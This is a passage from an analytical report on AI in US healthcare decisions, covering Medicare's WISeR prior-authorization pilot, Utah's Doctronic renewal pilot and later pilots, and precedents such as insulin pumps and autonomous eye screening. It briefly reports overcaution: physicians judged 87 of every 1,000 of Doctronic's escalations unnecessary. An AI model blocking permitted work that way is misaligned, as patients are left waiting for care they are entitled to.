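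The companies earn a percentage of Medicare's savings, so they benefit when patients receive fewer of these treatments. CMS told critics that the companies' incentive is to get decisions right the first time, and that it can cut payments or remove a company that performs badly, according to DLA Piper (2026). But the payment rules weaken that assurance. If a doctor doesn't request authorization, the claim goes through a review before Medicare pays it, and CMS's *WISeR Payment Methodology* allows the company to be paid for each of these reviews that ends in a refusal. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that sued for the programme's records, found that low quality scores reduce payments by only 5–10%.

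The same records show that two of the companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months. One of them, Virtix Health in Washington state, refused more than it approved. The count may include requests that doctors corrected and resubmitted, so it doesn't show how many patients went without treatment. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *CMS Slaps Its Own A.I. Contractor in Controversial WISeR Program* reports that CMS later ordered Virtix to file a corrective plan because it was missing deadlines.

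In Texas, officials estimated that 62% of requests were approved on the first try. Cohere Health, which handles that state, says its technology is "never used to deny care but rather to automate approvals", according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare*. Even if that is true, software that only approves requests can still determine which of the other 38% wait for a person.

Delays have been a common complaint. CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays* describes Bill Curry, a 65-year-old Oklahoma rancher who spent ten hours on the road over two trips to get one back injection. Abe Sutton, who runs the CMS centre in charge of WISeR, said the model is meant to cut inappropriate care without delaying appropriate care.

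The first independent measurement found a clear fall in treatment. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) reports on a study by Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett, who compared the six states with the rest of the country. From January to June, spinal steroid injections fell by 15.0% relative to their earlier level, and the other targeted services fell by 19.5%. TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* reports no significant change in services that didn't need authorization, so an unrelated cause is less likely.

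Neprash said the study couldn't show whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. The study also compared prior authorization with none, so it can't separate the effect of AI from that of added paperwork. Some doctors may have stopped requesting the treatments, in which case no human or AI reviewer would have seen those cases.

Appeal figures will reveal little about these refusals. After a refusal, a doctor can resubmit the request. But to use Medicare's ordinary appeal process, the doctor has to provide the treatment without authorization and wait for Medicare to refuse to pay, according to the National Law Review. Patients who can't risk the cost go without treatment and are never counted in the appeal figures.

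CMS has started to give one-year exemptions to providers who had at least 80% of their requests approved, according to Virtix Health's *July WISeR Updates* (2026). The programme's future is uncertain. Fu's *Medicare AI program made them suffer in pain. Now they want answers* reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, determined in May that CMS should have submitted WISeR to Congress before starting it. Members of both houses have introduced resolutions to repeal the programme.

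### How much protection the signature gives

The nursing-facility figures are the best available test of the rule that a person, rather than software, must make any refusal. When insurers refused these requests in June 2024, federal rules already required a qualified professional to review each medical refusal and consider the patient's circumstances. The insurers still reversed 95% of appealed refusals. Either the first reviewers lacked information that the hospital could have supplied, or they had it and made little use of it. In both cases, human review failed to prevent the wrong decision. The inspector general didn't report how many of these refusals began with an AI recommendation, so the figures are more direct evidence about human reviewers than about the software.

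Insurers' argument about consistency has some merit, because doctors disagree with each other and written criteria can reduce that disagreement. But the 19 companies refused between 0.4% and 23% of nursing-facility requests, even though they all have to follow Medicare's coverage rules. Differences between their patients could explain some of that range, but probably not a fiftyfold gap. Software may make each insurer's own decisions more consistent without reducing the differences between insurers.

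An insurer's reviewer has less reason than a treating doctor to look hard for a mistake. The reviewer never meets the patient, and a wrong refusal saves the insurer money unless someone appeals. Under the federal law on employee benefits, a member who sues successfully can usually recover the cost of the refused care but not compensation for the harm of going without it. The threat of a lawsuit, which may make a prescribing doctor more careful, is therefore much weaker for insurers.

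The figures that insurers must now publish won't show whether their reviewers are paying attention. A 2024 federal regulation made the first set due by March 31, 2026. Insurers report approval rates, refusal rates and response times for all medical services combined, according to KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain*. Those totals don't separate automatic approvals from human ones or show how often a physician overruled the software. An insurer could measure reviewers' attention directly by putting some requests that meet every criterion into the physicians' queue, marked as failing, and counting how many the physicians approve. It would have to correct any refusals before they reached a patient.

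## Utah's pilots: removing the doctor's sign-off in stages

Utah is the first American state to try removing the doctor's sign-off from AI prescribing in planned stages. Its first programme, Doctronic's prescription renewal service, began in December 2025. In October 2026 the state announced three more pilots, including one in which software chooses a patient's first acne medicine. Clinicians check every case at the start, and the state uses the record of those checks to decide whether they can check less. Doctronic was still in the first stage in October, according to Origo.

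### How Utah suspends its own rules

The Utah legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 and allowed it to relax state rules for a particular AI product for a limited time. The office says it needs the agreement of the agency that regulates the industry, which for doctors is the Division of Professional Licensing. Zach Boyd, the office's director, says in Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* that the scheme is for products without a "good regulatory pathway", because the law is ambiguous or forbids them.

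Doctronic and the state signed their 12-month agreement in October 2025, with an option to extend it once by up to 12 months. The service was live by December, according to Deseret News (2026), and the state announced it on January 6, 2026. Either side can end the agreement at any time and for any reason.

Under the agreement, the licensing division suspends three kinds of enforcement, including action against Doctronic for unlicensed practice when its software authorizes renewals under the agreed protocol. It also relaxes some telehealth rules, including the duty to keep a medical record and make it available to the patient. Doctronic must log every decision for others to review, but the patient's regular doctor may still find no note of the renewal.

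Under the third waiver, the division won't discipline a clinician simply for being the named prescriber on renewals that the AI decides, as long as the clinician has no direct contact with the patient or another provider. An injured patient can still sue.

### What Doctronic may renew, and in what stages

The formulary has about 190 common medicines, including statins, antidepressants, contraceptive pills, asthma inhalers and tablets for diabetes and high blood pressure. It excludes controlled substances, injectables and short courses of antibiotics. Clinical experts working with the state had several riskier drugs removed before the launch. The list still included apixaban and rivaroxaban, blood thinners that can cause serious bleeding, and flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug that can cause dangerous rhythms.

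A patient pays $4 per renewal, according to Mondaq's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. Doctronic pays for the identity check, which also stops someone from opening several accounts to collect extra supplies. A patient can renew each medicine only a limited number of times before seeing a clinician in person or by video. Doctronic's ordinary video visits cost $39.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy agreed to three phases of physician review.

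| Phase | Patients | Physician review | What Doctronic measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every case, before the order reaches the pharmacy | AI approval rate, agreement with physicians, technical success |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every case, after the order has gone out | The same, plus how often patients and pharmacists ask for a physician |
| 3 | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month | The same, plus patient satisfaction and speed |

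The agreement requires Doctronic to report how often physicians agree with its software, but it sets no pass mark for this or any of the other measures. Utah did set thresholds for Legion Health, another company with a renewal pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce lists them as more than 98% agreement and later more than 99%. Legion's software must also pass a case to a clinician if it detects pregnancy, mania or suicidal thoughts.

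News accounts disagree about the phases. Fierce Healthcare reported that Doctronic samples 10% of cases in the second phase, but under the agreement physicians review all of them. Mondaq reported that physicians review the first 250 renewals in each drug class, rather than the first 250 patients. That would be a much harder test, because the formulary has at least nine classes and Doctronic would need at least 2,250 reviewed renewals before the software could act alone in every class. With 250 patients in total, physicians might review renewals for only a dozen people on blood thinners.

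### The 500-case comparison

Doctronic's main evidence before launch was a study of 500 urgent-care telehealth visits, which it gave to the state with its proposal. The company compared its AI's conclusions with those of the clinicians who handled the visits. The leading diagnosis matched in 81% of cases and the treatment plan in 99.2%. Doctronic also reported no clinical hallucinations (invented medical facts). Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that the data impressed Utah's Department of Commerce.

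In the roughly 95 cases where the diagnoses differed, expert reviewers judged the AI's better in 36.1%, or about 34. The other 61 or so could include ties as well as cases where the clinician's diagnosis was better. Treatment plans probably matched more often than diagnoses because many urgent-care complaints get similar treatment. A cold and mild sinusitis, for example, may both call for rest and a painkiller.

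The study is weak support for a renewal service. Both of Doctronic's founders co-wrote it, and software that matches a clinician can still be wrong. More importantly, urgent care mostly involves working out what is wrong with someone who feels ill. The woman renewing her lisinopril already has a diagnosis and may feel fine. The software has to find out whether anything has changed since her doctor chose the drug, and a high score on sore throats and rashes is little evidence that it can.

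### The first five months

In May 2026, the state published results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a physician. The first physician to review the renewal recommendations agreed with 91% of them and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the rest. A second physician then reviewed the disputed cases. Overall, at least one physician thought renewal appropriate in 97% of the cases where the AI recommended it.

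The percentages are easier to compare as counts per 1,000 requests.

| What happened | Requests per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| **AI recommended renewal** | **720** |
| First physician agreed | 655 |
| Only the second physician agreed | 43 |
| Neither agreed | 22 |
| **AI escalated the case** | **280** |
| Physician agreed that it needed escalation | 193 |
| Physician thought the AI overcautious | 87 |

The 97% figure, or about 698 of the 720, favors the software. A second physician reviewed only the cases the first had doubts about, so the second review could raise the score but not lower it. If second physicians had also read the 655 cases the first physicians approved and questioned 5% of them, another 33 renewals would have been disputed. The 91% figure is a fairer measure of how often one physician reading the file would have approved the order.

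The reviewing physicians all worked with Doctronic and judged each renewal from the information the AI had collected, so they would probably miss anything it had failed to ask about. Utah told its medical board in a slide presentation, *Healthcare AI*, that it had started an independent evaluation and that third parties would validate the reported data.

In the same presentation, the state said reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. This is a reasonable defence of the 91%, because no software can agree with every physician when the physicians themselves disagree. But agreement is a poor test of safety, because two physicians working from the same incomplete file can easily make the same mistake.

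Neither Fierce Healthcare nor TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives the number of cases, though Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. With 250 requests, 180 would have been recommended for renewal, and the 95% confidence interval around the 91% agreement rate would run from about 86% to 94%. With 50 requests, it would run from about 77% to 97%. Both intervals are below Legion's 98% threshold, so the pilot would fall short of it unless Legion and the state count agreement more leniently.

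If the same pattern held in later phases, then in phase two the 65 renewals per 1,000 requests that the first physician questioned would go to the pharmacy before a physician saw them. In phase three, with a 5–10% sample, a physician would review only three to seven of those 65. Many would be harmless, since second physicians approved about two-thirds of them. But patients would usually also get their tablets when neither physician would have supported the renewal.

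In return, physicians would see about two-thirds fewer cases. They now see all 1,000, but in phase three they would see the 280 escalated cases and between 36 and 72 of the renewals. Doctronic could cut the number further by making the software less cautious. Adam Oskowitz, one of its founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more medicines. If it did, the software would probably also approve some of the 193 cases that physicians agreed needed attention. The state's AI office said that overcaution was welcome in a new system and that it wasn't rushing to reduce it.

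About three months in, no one had reported a serious safety incident to the state. Doctronic had analysed the cases in which its physicians disagreed with the software and rated the risk in each as minor to moderate at most. An outside security test found that people might be able to deliberately misuse the system, although the state thought harm to ordinary users was unlikely. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy acknowledged on its page *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that it had no robust evidence of benefit. It had heard anecdotes about round-the-clock service and help in several languages, but had left most measurement of patient outcomes to later phases.

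That order makes sense for safety, but it means the state must decide whether to drop sign-off before it can see how much faster renewals would be without it. Faster access is the main reason for dropping sign-off, so the state could at least record how long each case waits for its physician. Removing sign-off would gain patients little if the usual wait is ten minutes, but someone who has run out of tablets would benefit more if it is two days.

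### The medical board's objections

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote to the state on April 20 asking it to suspend the programme immediately. Its members had learned of the agreement only after the service was live. They argued that every renewal requires a new clinical decision about the dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works. They also argued that people with medical backgrounds should review such proposals in advance.

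The state refused the next day. In the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), officials argued mainly that a physician was reviewing every decision, so the pilot was "already operating safely at the standard of care". They added that several medical professionals had vetted the plan and that the final version included many of their suggested safeguards. They also noted that 11 of the board's 14 members had signed the letter outside a public meeting, which they considered contrary to the state's open-meetings law.

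Each side overstated its case. Clinic staff and pharmacists already handle some renewals without a prescriber, so the fresh clinical decision the board wants each time isn't ordinary practice. But the simulation with planted errors showed that a physician's review doesn't by itself make a service safe. The state's reply mainly defended phase one, but the harder decision is whether to move beyond it. Officials promised that Doctronic would have to demonstrate "consistent safety" first, but didn't define the term.

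At its May meeting, the board voted unanimously to ratify the letter and put it on the record, according to the Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026). Two public members of the board explained at the meeting why they hadn't signed it. Alan Smith, the chair, said the software could only be as good as the information it received, and that patients leave things out, whether they mean to or not. Patients also leave things out when they talk to doctors, but a doctor with their full record can check it for missing information.

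In June the board held a special session on AI. Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026) record that the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the country's licensing boards, had written guidance for AI that assists a clinician but none for AI that acts alone. James Sutton, a physician assistant on the board, complained that the discussion had begun with how to do this instead of whether to do it. Boyd has since said his office and the board have formed a working group. The office also asked the board for help evaluating about 40 new proposals.

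Outside groups mostly sided with the board. The American College of Physicians urged it to oppose any move to autonomous renewals unless independently validated evidence shows they are safe and effective. Public Citizen argues in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) that renewal isn't a low-risk administrative task, because a patient may have developed side effects, started another medicine or missed a blood test. The College's condition is useful. Doctronic's results so far don't meet it, but results from a good independent evaluation could.

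### Changes to records, drugs and liability

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy responded to the criticism in its May 6 memorandum. It didn't require patients to share an EHR, partly because an estimated 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, and many of them would have no recent record to share. Patients who decline to share one would have to give a reason, so the state could learn whether the obstacle is privacy, technical trouble or the lack of a doctor.

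For the riskier medicines, the office proposed putting clinicians back into the process:

- **Flecainide** would come off the formulary, along with similar heart-rhythm drugs.
- **Apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel**, which reduce clotting, would require questions about bleeding, signs of a stroke, new painkillers and planned surgery before each renewal. Any "yes" would send the case to a physician. The first supply would last 30 days, and the patient would have to see a physician at about day 90 and twice a year after that, with current laboratory results on file.
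- **Prednisone** and similar steroids would no longer be renewable as short courses. Patients taking prednisone long term would see a physician at day 60 and then every three months.

These rules concentrate doctors' time on the patients for whom a missed error would do the most harm. They also make the service less convenient. Someone who uses Doctronic because she can't get a doctor's appointment may not be able to get one by day 90 either, unless the company provides it.

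The office also objected to Doctronic's terms of service, which stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice", denied any doctor–patient relationship and capped each claim at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. A patient paying $4 a month could therefore recover at most $200, even if a wrongly renewed blood thinner caused a bleed in the brain. The office wanted Doctronic to delete the malpractice clause and lift the cap for pilot renewals, because the software was doing work that exposes a doctor to malpractice claims.

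The state's later presentation to the board lists clearer liability terms, better requirements for records and one drug removed from the formulary, though HealthDay reports two. The presentation mentions a clarified process for "certain drugs" but not the compulsory visits. According to TechTarget, Michelle Mello, whose research on liability appears earlier, still considered the contract unclear about who pays when an AI prescribing error injures a patient. She also warned of "scope creep", in which a company makes large changes to a tool after its approval without the same scrutiny.

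### The FDA's position

Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported in July that the FDA had signalled it didn't plan to intervene. This removes Doctronic's most immediate federal obstacle, but it doesn't exempt the company from federal rules, and the agency could change its mind. Utah's agreement makes the company responsible for getting any federal permission it needs.

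The legal question will also become harder if the pilot reaches phase two, because software that sends its conclusion straight to the pharmacy doesn't qualify for the exclusion for decision support. If the FDA still did nothing, Utah would be the only regulator examining the software before patients relied on it, and the state's office doesn't require the kind of evidence the FDA requires for a new device.

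### The October 2026 pilots

On October 5 the state announced agreements with Nolla Health, August AI and Expect Fitness. Nolla's agreement goes furthest because its software issues initial prescriptions. The software serves adults in Utah with mild or moderate acne and can choose among eight medicines, all applied to the skin. The patient scans their face with a phone and enters a medical history. The software rates how oily the skin is, scores the acne from clear to severe, picks a treatment and sends the prescription to a pharmacy.

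A physician reviews the first 100 patients' prescriptions before they go out. For the next 400 patients, the software prescribes on its own and a physician reviews the prescriptions weekly. After that, a physician checks at least 10% of prescriptions once a month. The pilot's threshold for agreement between the software and the reviewing physicians is 95%, which allows five disagreements in 100 patients. Software with a true agreement rate of only 90% would still have about a 6% chance of meeting that threshold by luck. A review of 100 cases is therefore enough to expose a bad system, but too small to distinguish a good system from a fairly good one.

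In KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026), Boyd said acne was a suitable choice because it is common and comparatively low risk. The most likely side effects of treatment are redness, dryness and peeling. An initial prescription requires a diagnosis, and software could mistake rosacea, which also causes red bumps on the face, for acne. But a reviewing physician can look at the same photographs the software used, so the review is more informative than it is for lisinopril, where the decisive fact may be a kidney test result missing from the file.

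Nolla also met the medical board before its approval, and the board chose the physician who will oversee the reviews. A reviewer from outside the company has less reason to be lenient. The state seems to have learned from the argument over Doctronic. As with Doctronic, no clinician will write the prescriptions, but each will carry a clinician's name.

Nolla promotes its app as cheaper than a dermatologist, whose visits typically cost $150–300. The pilot costs about $5 a month, and medicines that a pharmacy mixes to order cost about $50 a month. A patient who needs one of these medicines would spend about $165 in three months, which is similar to the low end of the price range for a dermatologist's visit, though the visit price doesn't include medicine. The saving is therefore likely to be largest for patients who can use an ordinary cream.

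August AI's pilot resembles Doctronic's. Its software checks a patient's identity and Surescripts record, looks for drug interactions and gaps in treatment, screens for suicidal thoughts, and renews long-term medicines for adults in stable health. Expect Fitness deals with pelvic floor problems, such as incontinence after childbirth. According to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), its software turns questionnaire answers into diagnosis codes, then drafts an exercise plan from them, which a physical therapist reviews in the initial phase. HealthDay reports that both companies need written approval from regulators before they reduce human oversight. This is an improvement on Doctronic's agreement, which defines its phases only by the number of patients.

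Two large health systems, Intermountain Health and University of Utah Health, have also signed agreements that will let them test AI tools and report the results. Intermountain's chief strategy officer told KPCW that up to 40% of today's providers could retire by 2035. If he is right, more patients may be unable to get a renewal without AI, which would strengthen the case for accepting some risk.

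### What a record without serious harm can show

If Doctronic finishes phase one without serious harm to any of its 250 patients, the true risk could still be as high as about 1.2% per patient. At that rate, the chance of all 250 avoiding harm would be 0.988²⁵⁰, or about 5%, which statisticians usually treat as the limit of what they will attribute to luck. In general, a record of n cases with no serious events leaves room for a true rate of up to about 3/n.

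| Stage, if nobody comes to serious harm | Cases (n) | Highest plausible rate (3/n) |
|---|---|---|
| Nolla, stage one | 100 | 3% |
| Doctronic, phase one | 250 | 1.2% |
| Nolla, stage two | 400 | 0.75% |
| Doctronic, phase two | 1,000 | 0.3% |

The true rate may be far lower than these limits. But a rate of 1.2% would mean serious harm to 120 of every 10,000 patients, which would be unacceptable for routine renewals. Ruling out a rate above one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 cases without a serious event.

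The rule also assumes that someone notices every event. Doctronic has to report adverse outcomes of which it "becomes aware", but a patient who collapses at home may never tell the company. If Doctronic hears about only half of the serious events, having none reported among 250 patients is compatible with a true rate as high as 2.4%.

In phase one, physicians can stop bad renewals before they cause harm, so a clean record reflects both the software and the physicians. To judge the software alone, the state needs to know how many dangerous recommendations the physicians stopped and how many they probably missed. If physicians would catch only 40% of dangerous recommendations, as in the earlier invented example, and they found none in 250 cases, the software could still be making such recommendations in up to about 3% of cases (3 divided by 100, which is 40% of 250).

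An overall rate can hide a much higher rate in a small group. If 12 of the 250 patients take blood thinners and none of them has a serious bleed, the true rate of serious bleeds among patients on those drugs could still be as high as 22%. This is a good reason to have the separate rules the state proposed for blood thinners, and to count cases by drug class before relaxing review.

The record also becomes weaker evidence when the service changes. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company hopes to add medicines such as GLP-1 drugs, which people inject for diabetes or weight loss. Two hundred and fifty uneventful renewals of tablets would be little evidence about how the service handles those drugs. The same would be true if the company replaced the underlying model or adjusted it to escalate fewer cases.

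Evidence would accumulate slowly in phase three. At 1,000 renewals a month, a 5–10% sample gives physicians 50 to 100 cases. They would need 30 to 60 months to review 3,000 cases, which is enough to rule out a serious-error rate above 0.1% only if they find no serious errors. The state could learn more by tracking all patients through pharmacy, hospital and death records, which would also reveal harm that doesn't appear in the AI's file. It would need the same data on patients who renew through ordinary clinics for comparison, because nobody knows how often those renewals cause serious harm.

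## Care that already runs without a signature for each case

Utah's pilots are unusual because the software interviews patients, but autonomous devices aren't new in medicine. Some insulin pumps adjust doses automatically, and a camera in a family doctor's office can screen for eye disease without a doctor reading the photographs. Pharmacists and nurses also supply medicines under rules approved in advance.

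### Insulin pumps that change the dose

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, so they have to take it. Too little insulin damages the eyes and kidneys over the years, and an overdose can cause a seizure or death within hours. In automated insulin delivery, a sensor under the skin measures glucose about every five minutes. An algorithm predicts where the glucose level is heading, then raises, lowers or stops the flow of insulin from a pump. A clinician prescribes the system and sets values such as the usual hourly dose and how much one unit of insulin is expected to lower the patient's glucose. With most systems, the patient still enters the carbohydrates in each meal.

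The algorithm can adjust the dose up to 288 times a day, far too often for a doctor to approve each change. Before the algorithm, patients chose their own doses several times a day by following their clinician's instructions, so doctors weren't approving each dose then either. The software therefore took over decisions from patients, and researchers could test whether it made those decisions better than patients did.

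The main trial is *Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes* (Brown, Kovatchev and colleagues, 2019). Of its 168 participants, all aged 14 or older, 112 used an automated system called Control-IQ and 56 used a pump and sensor without that automation. The review *New closed-loop insulin systems* reports that the share of time with glucose in the target range rose from 61% to 71% with Control-IQ and stayed at 59% without it. The 10-point rise is about 2.4 hours a day. The Control-IQ group also spent less time with dangerously low glucose. A pooled analysis of seven trials, *Daytime and nighttime glycemic control with control-IQ technology vs. standard therapy*, found a similar gain of about 12 points but no clear reduction in daytime lows.

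The gains look larger in type 2 diabetes, in which the body responds poorly to insulin. Ali, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Closed‐Loop Automated Insulin Delivery in Patients With Type 2 Diabetes*, pooled ten randomized trials with 786 people and found that time in range rose by 22 percentage points, or more than five hours a day. *Automated Insulin Delivery for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes* describes a trial in which 26 people on dialysis spent 53% of the time in range with a fully automated system and 38% with conventional treatment. One person had a severe episode of low glucose during the automated period, while the algorithm wasn't running. Patients therefore still need to know how to manage their insulin when the automation stops.

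In its 2026 guidelines, the American Diabetes Association calls automated insulin delivery "the preferred insulin delivery system" for everyone with type 1 diabetes, according to Close Concerns' *ADA publishes 2026 Standards of Care*. It has also dropped its advice that patients meet certain treatment requirements before starting.

Under ordinary law, a patient injured by a faulty algorithm would normally sue the manufacturer, and one injured by badly chosen settings would sue the clinician. It may be hard to tell which was at fault, especially if the patient also entered a meal incorrectly, but investigators can examine the device's log of readings and doses.

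Doctors probably accept this arrangement because glucose is measured frequently. The drug's safety can't be the reason, since insulin is much more dangerous than lisinopril. If the pump gives slightly too much, the next readings show glucose falling and the algorithm cuts the flow. The pump can't remove insulin already in the body, so the limits on each dose matter.

### LumineticsCore and screening for diabetic eye disease

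Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Treatment works best before the patient notices symptoms, but fewer than half of Americans with diabetes get the recommended eye examinations. LumineticsCore, formerly IDx-DR, lets primary care clinics do the screening. In 2018 it became the first diagnostic AI that the FDA authorized to give a result without a clinician interpreting the image.

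A member of the clinic's staff takes two photographs of each eye. One algorithm checks their quality and, if they aren't good enough, prompts the staff member to retake them or use drops to widen the pupils. A second algorithm checks for specific signs of damage, including small bulges in the blood vessels, bleeding and fatty deposits, and combines its findings into a single result. If the result shows more than mild disease, the clinic refers the patient to an eye specialist; otherwise, the patient returns for another screening in a year.

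In *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known eye disease at ten primary care sites. Existing staff operated the system after four hours of training. An expert reading centre judged each patient separately, using wider photographs and a scan of the retina's thickness. Researchers could compare the two results for 819 people.

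| Software's result | More than mild disease | No disease or mild disease |
|---|---|---|
| Disease detected | 173 | 65 |
| Disease not detected | 25 | 556 |

The software found 87% of the people with disease and correctly cleared about 90% of those without it. It detected all 16 people with the most advanced form. Of the 581 people with a negative result, 25 (4%) had disease that required a specialist. The reading centre had no complete result for another 40 people. If the software had been wrong about all of them, its detection rate would have fallen to 81%. Abràmoff founded the company that made the system.

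These errors look more acceptable compared with the alternatives. Abràmoff and colleagues note that in earlier studies using the same standard, ophthalmologists looking into the eye found between 33% and 73% of cases. In patients who never see an ophthalmologist, the disease goes undetected. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* cites a randomized trial in which autonomous screening raised the completion rate among young people with diabetes to 100%.

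The software looks for only one disease, though. In the pivotal trial, it gave a negative result to six people with a possible sign of glaucoma and 13 with possible signs of macular degeneration. Both diseases can cause blindness, and an eye doctor might have noticed the signs. A patient could easily take "not detected" to mean that their eyes are healthy, so the clinic has to explain what the test doesn't check for.

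Later results vary with the patients and the grading. *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* found that the system detected 94% of severe cases when the photographs were usable, and a smaller share when the researchers included patients whose photographs were missing or unreadable. In a Dutch study described in *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management*, the system detected 91% of cases needing referral under one grading scale and 68% under another. There is much less evidence on whether patients keep their sight. *A Roadmap for National Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Croatia* notes that most studies of AI eye screening measure accuracy.

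*Artificial intelligence in retinal care* says that more than 1,000 clinics have the system, citing its maker, Digital Diagnostics. The company accepts liability by contract, which the article calls "innovative but exceptional". The primary care doctor therefore doesn't have to answer for a retinal diagnosis they aren't trained to make. The clinic would presumably still be responsible if it got a positive result and never arranged the referral.

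### Eye screening in Europe

European health services have tested similar software on a larger scale. EyeArt, another retinal system, detected 95.7% of cases needing referral in 30,405 screening episodes from England's national programme, according to *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints*. It carries the CE mark, which allows its manufacturer to sell it in the European Union.

In Spain, NaIA-RD checks the quality of retinal photographs and proposes a result to the general practitioner who reads them. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* reports on more than 42,000 patients screened before and after NaIA-RD was introduced, and general practitioners detected more disease with it. The researchers also found that letting the software act alone would cut clinicians' workload to less than a quarter without missing any sight-threatening disease.

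The Spanish service thus had results for the software alone while general practitioners were still reading the photographs. Such results are fairly easy to get in retinal screening because ophthalmologists can grade the same photographs later. As long as the general practitioner makes the decision, the practitioner and the health service are responsible for it as usual. If the practitioner no longer made it, patients would rely more on claims against the health service or the manufacturer.

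### Refills and standing orders

Other arrangements use no AI. Most states' rules on emergency refills require pharmacists to try in good faith to reach the prescriber first. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy names only Arizona and Oklahoma as limiting such refills to declared states of emergency. People often call emergency refill rules Kevin's laws, after Kevin Houdeshell, an Ohio man with diabetes who died in 2014 after he ran out of insulin over a holiday and couldn't get a refill. Legislators were responding to the harm caused by waiting for a doctor's authorization.

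The pharmacist can question the patient, notice that she looks unwell or refuse to supply the drug, and answers to a licensing board for that decision. The law still requires a licensed person in each case, even though that person is no longer the prescriber. This arrangement is therefore a weaker precedent for software than Utah's office suggested when it defended the Doctronic pilot.

A clinic's refill protocol for lisinopril might let staff renew the drug for 90 days if the patient has had a visit, a kidney test and an acceptable blood pressure reading within the past year. The physicians who approved the protocol are responsible for its contents, and the clinic is responsible for making sure staff follow it. A supervisor can check whether they did by looking at the patient's file. But if the protocol has a mistake, such as omitting a check for pregnancy, staff will repeat it with every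 patient.

A standing order works in much the same way but can cover people the physician has never met. Under a typical order for flu vaccine, a nurse asks each patient about past severe reactions and vaccinates anyone who meets the criteria. Many American states have used standing orders for naloxone, which reverses opioid overdoses. A state health official signs one order, approving a rule instead of each case, and pharmacists can then supply the drug to anyone the order covers. This is easy to accept for naloxone because the drug does little to someone who hasn't taken opioids, while going without it during an overdose can be fatal.

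### Nonprescription drugs with a screening step

The FDA has created another route that needs no prescriber. The agency normally lets a company sell a drug without a prescription only if ordinary buyers can tell from the label whether it is right for them. Under the FDA's *Nonprescription Drug Product with an Additional Condition for Nonprescription Use* (2024), when the label isn't enough, a company can add a step, such as an online questionnaire, that buyers must pass to get the drug without a prescription.

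The company has to show that the step is necessary and that it helps people choose or use the drug correctly. It must also tell the FDA exactly which answers count as passing and how the step will operate. If it runs the step differently, the drug is misbranded. The company has to report failures, including cases where someone got the drug without passing, within 15 days of having the basic facts. It must keep the records for ten years.

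Hayes (2025), in *Convergence*, reports that the rule took effect on May 27, 2025, after delays. Theresa Michele, who heads the FDA's office for nonprescription drugs, described the ideal candidate as a drug with simple dosing, few interactions, no laboratory monitoring and no boxed warning (the FDA's most prominent safety warning). Lisinopril would be a poor fit because doctors monitor patients' kidney function and the label has a boxed warning about harm to a foetus.

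As of November 2026, FDA had approved no products of this kind, according to its *7 Things to Know About the Nonprescription Drug Product*. Political support for wider access has been strong but may not last. Marty Makary, then the FDA commissioner, said in February that "everything should be over the counter" unless it is unsafe, addictive or needs monitoring, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA to drop 2-study requirement, eyes broader OTC access*. He left the agency in May (McGovern, 2026, *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program*).

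### The rosuvastatin trial

The best evidence for such a screening step comes from a trial of rosuvastatin, a statin that lowers LDL cholesterol, the kind that clogs arteries. Cleveland Clinic's *Web App Enables Safe, Effective Nonprescription Statin Use* describes the trial, in which people entered their medical history, medicines, blood pressure and cholesterol results into a web application. The application applies a published guideline and gives one of three answers: "OK to use", "Ask a doctor" or "Do not use".

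Of 12,624 people who completed the questions, 10,332 (82%) got "Do not use". The others could book a video visit with a clinician, who didn't know their answers. The clinician interviewed them, looked at verified test results and decided independently whether they should take the drug. In all, 1,196 people took part. Those who qualified could buy up to 90 days of tablets at a time and had to pass a shorter screen before each new order.

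The application's assessment matched the clinician's in 90.7% of cases at the start. By the end of the six-month treatment period, their assessments of whether the person should be using the drug matched in 98.1% of cases. LDL cholesterol fell by an average of 35.5%, about what doctors would expect, and no one had a serious adverse event related to the drug.

The statin trial's 90.7% agreement is almost the same as the 91% for Doctronic's renewals, but it is much stronger evidence because the trial's clinicians worked from separate information and didn't see the participants' answers. They could catch a patient who had mistyped a cholesterol result or left out a medicine, whereas Doctronic's physicians relied on what its software had collected. The clinicians still disagreed with the trial's software about roughly 111 of the 1,196 participants.

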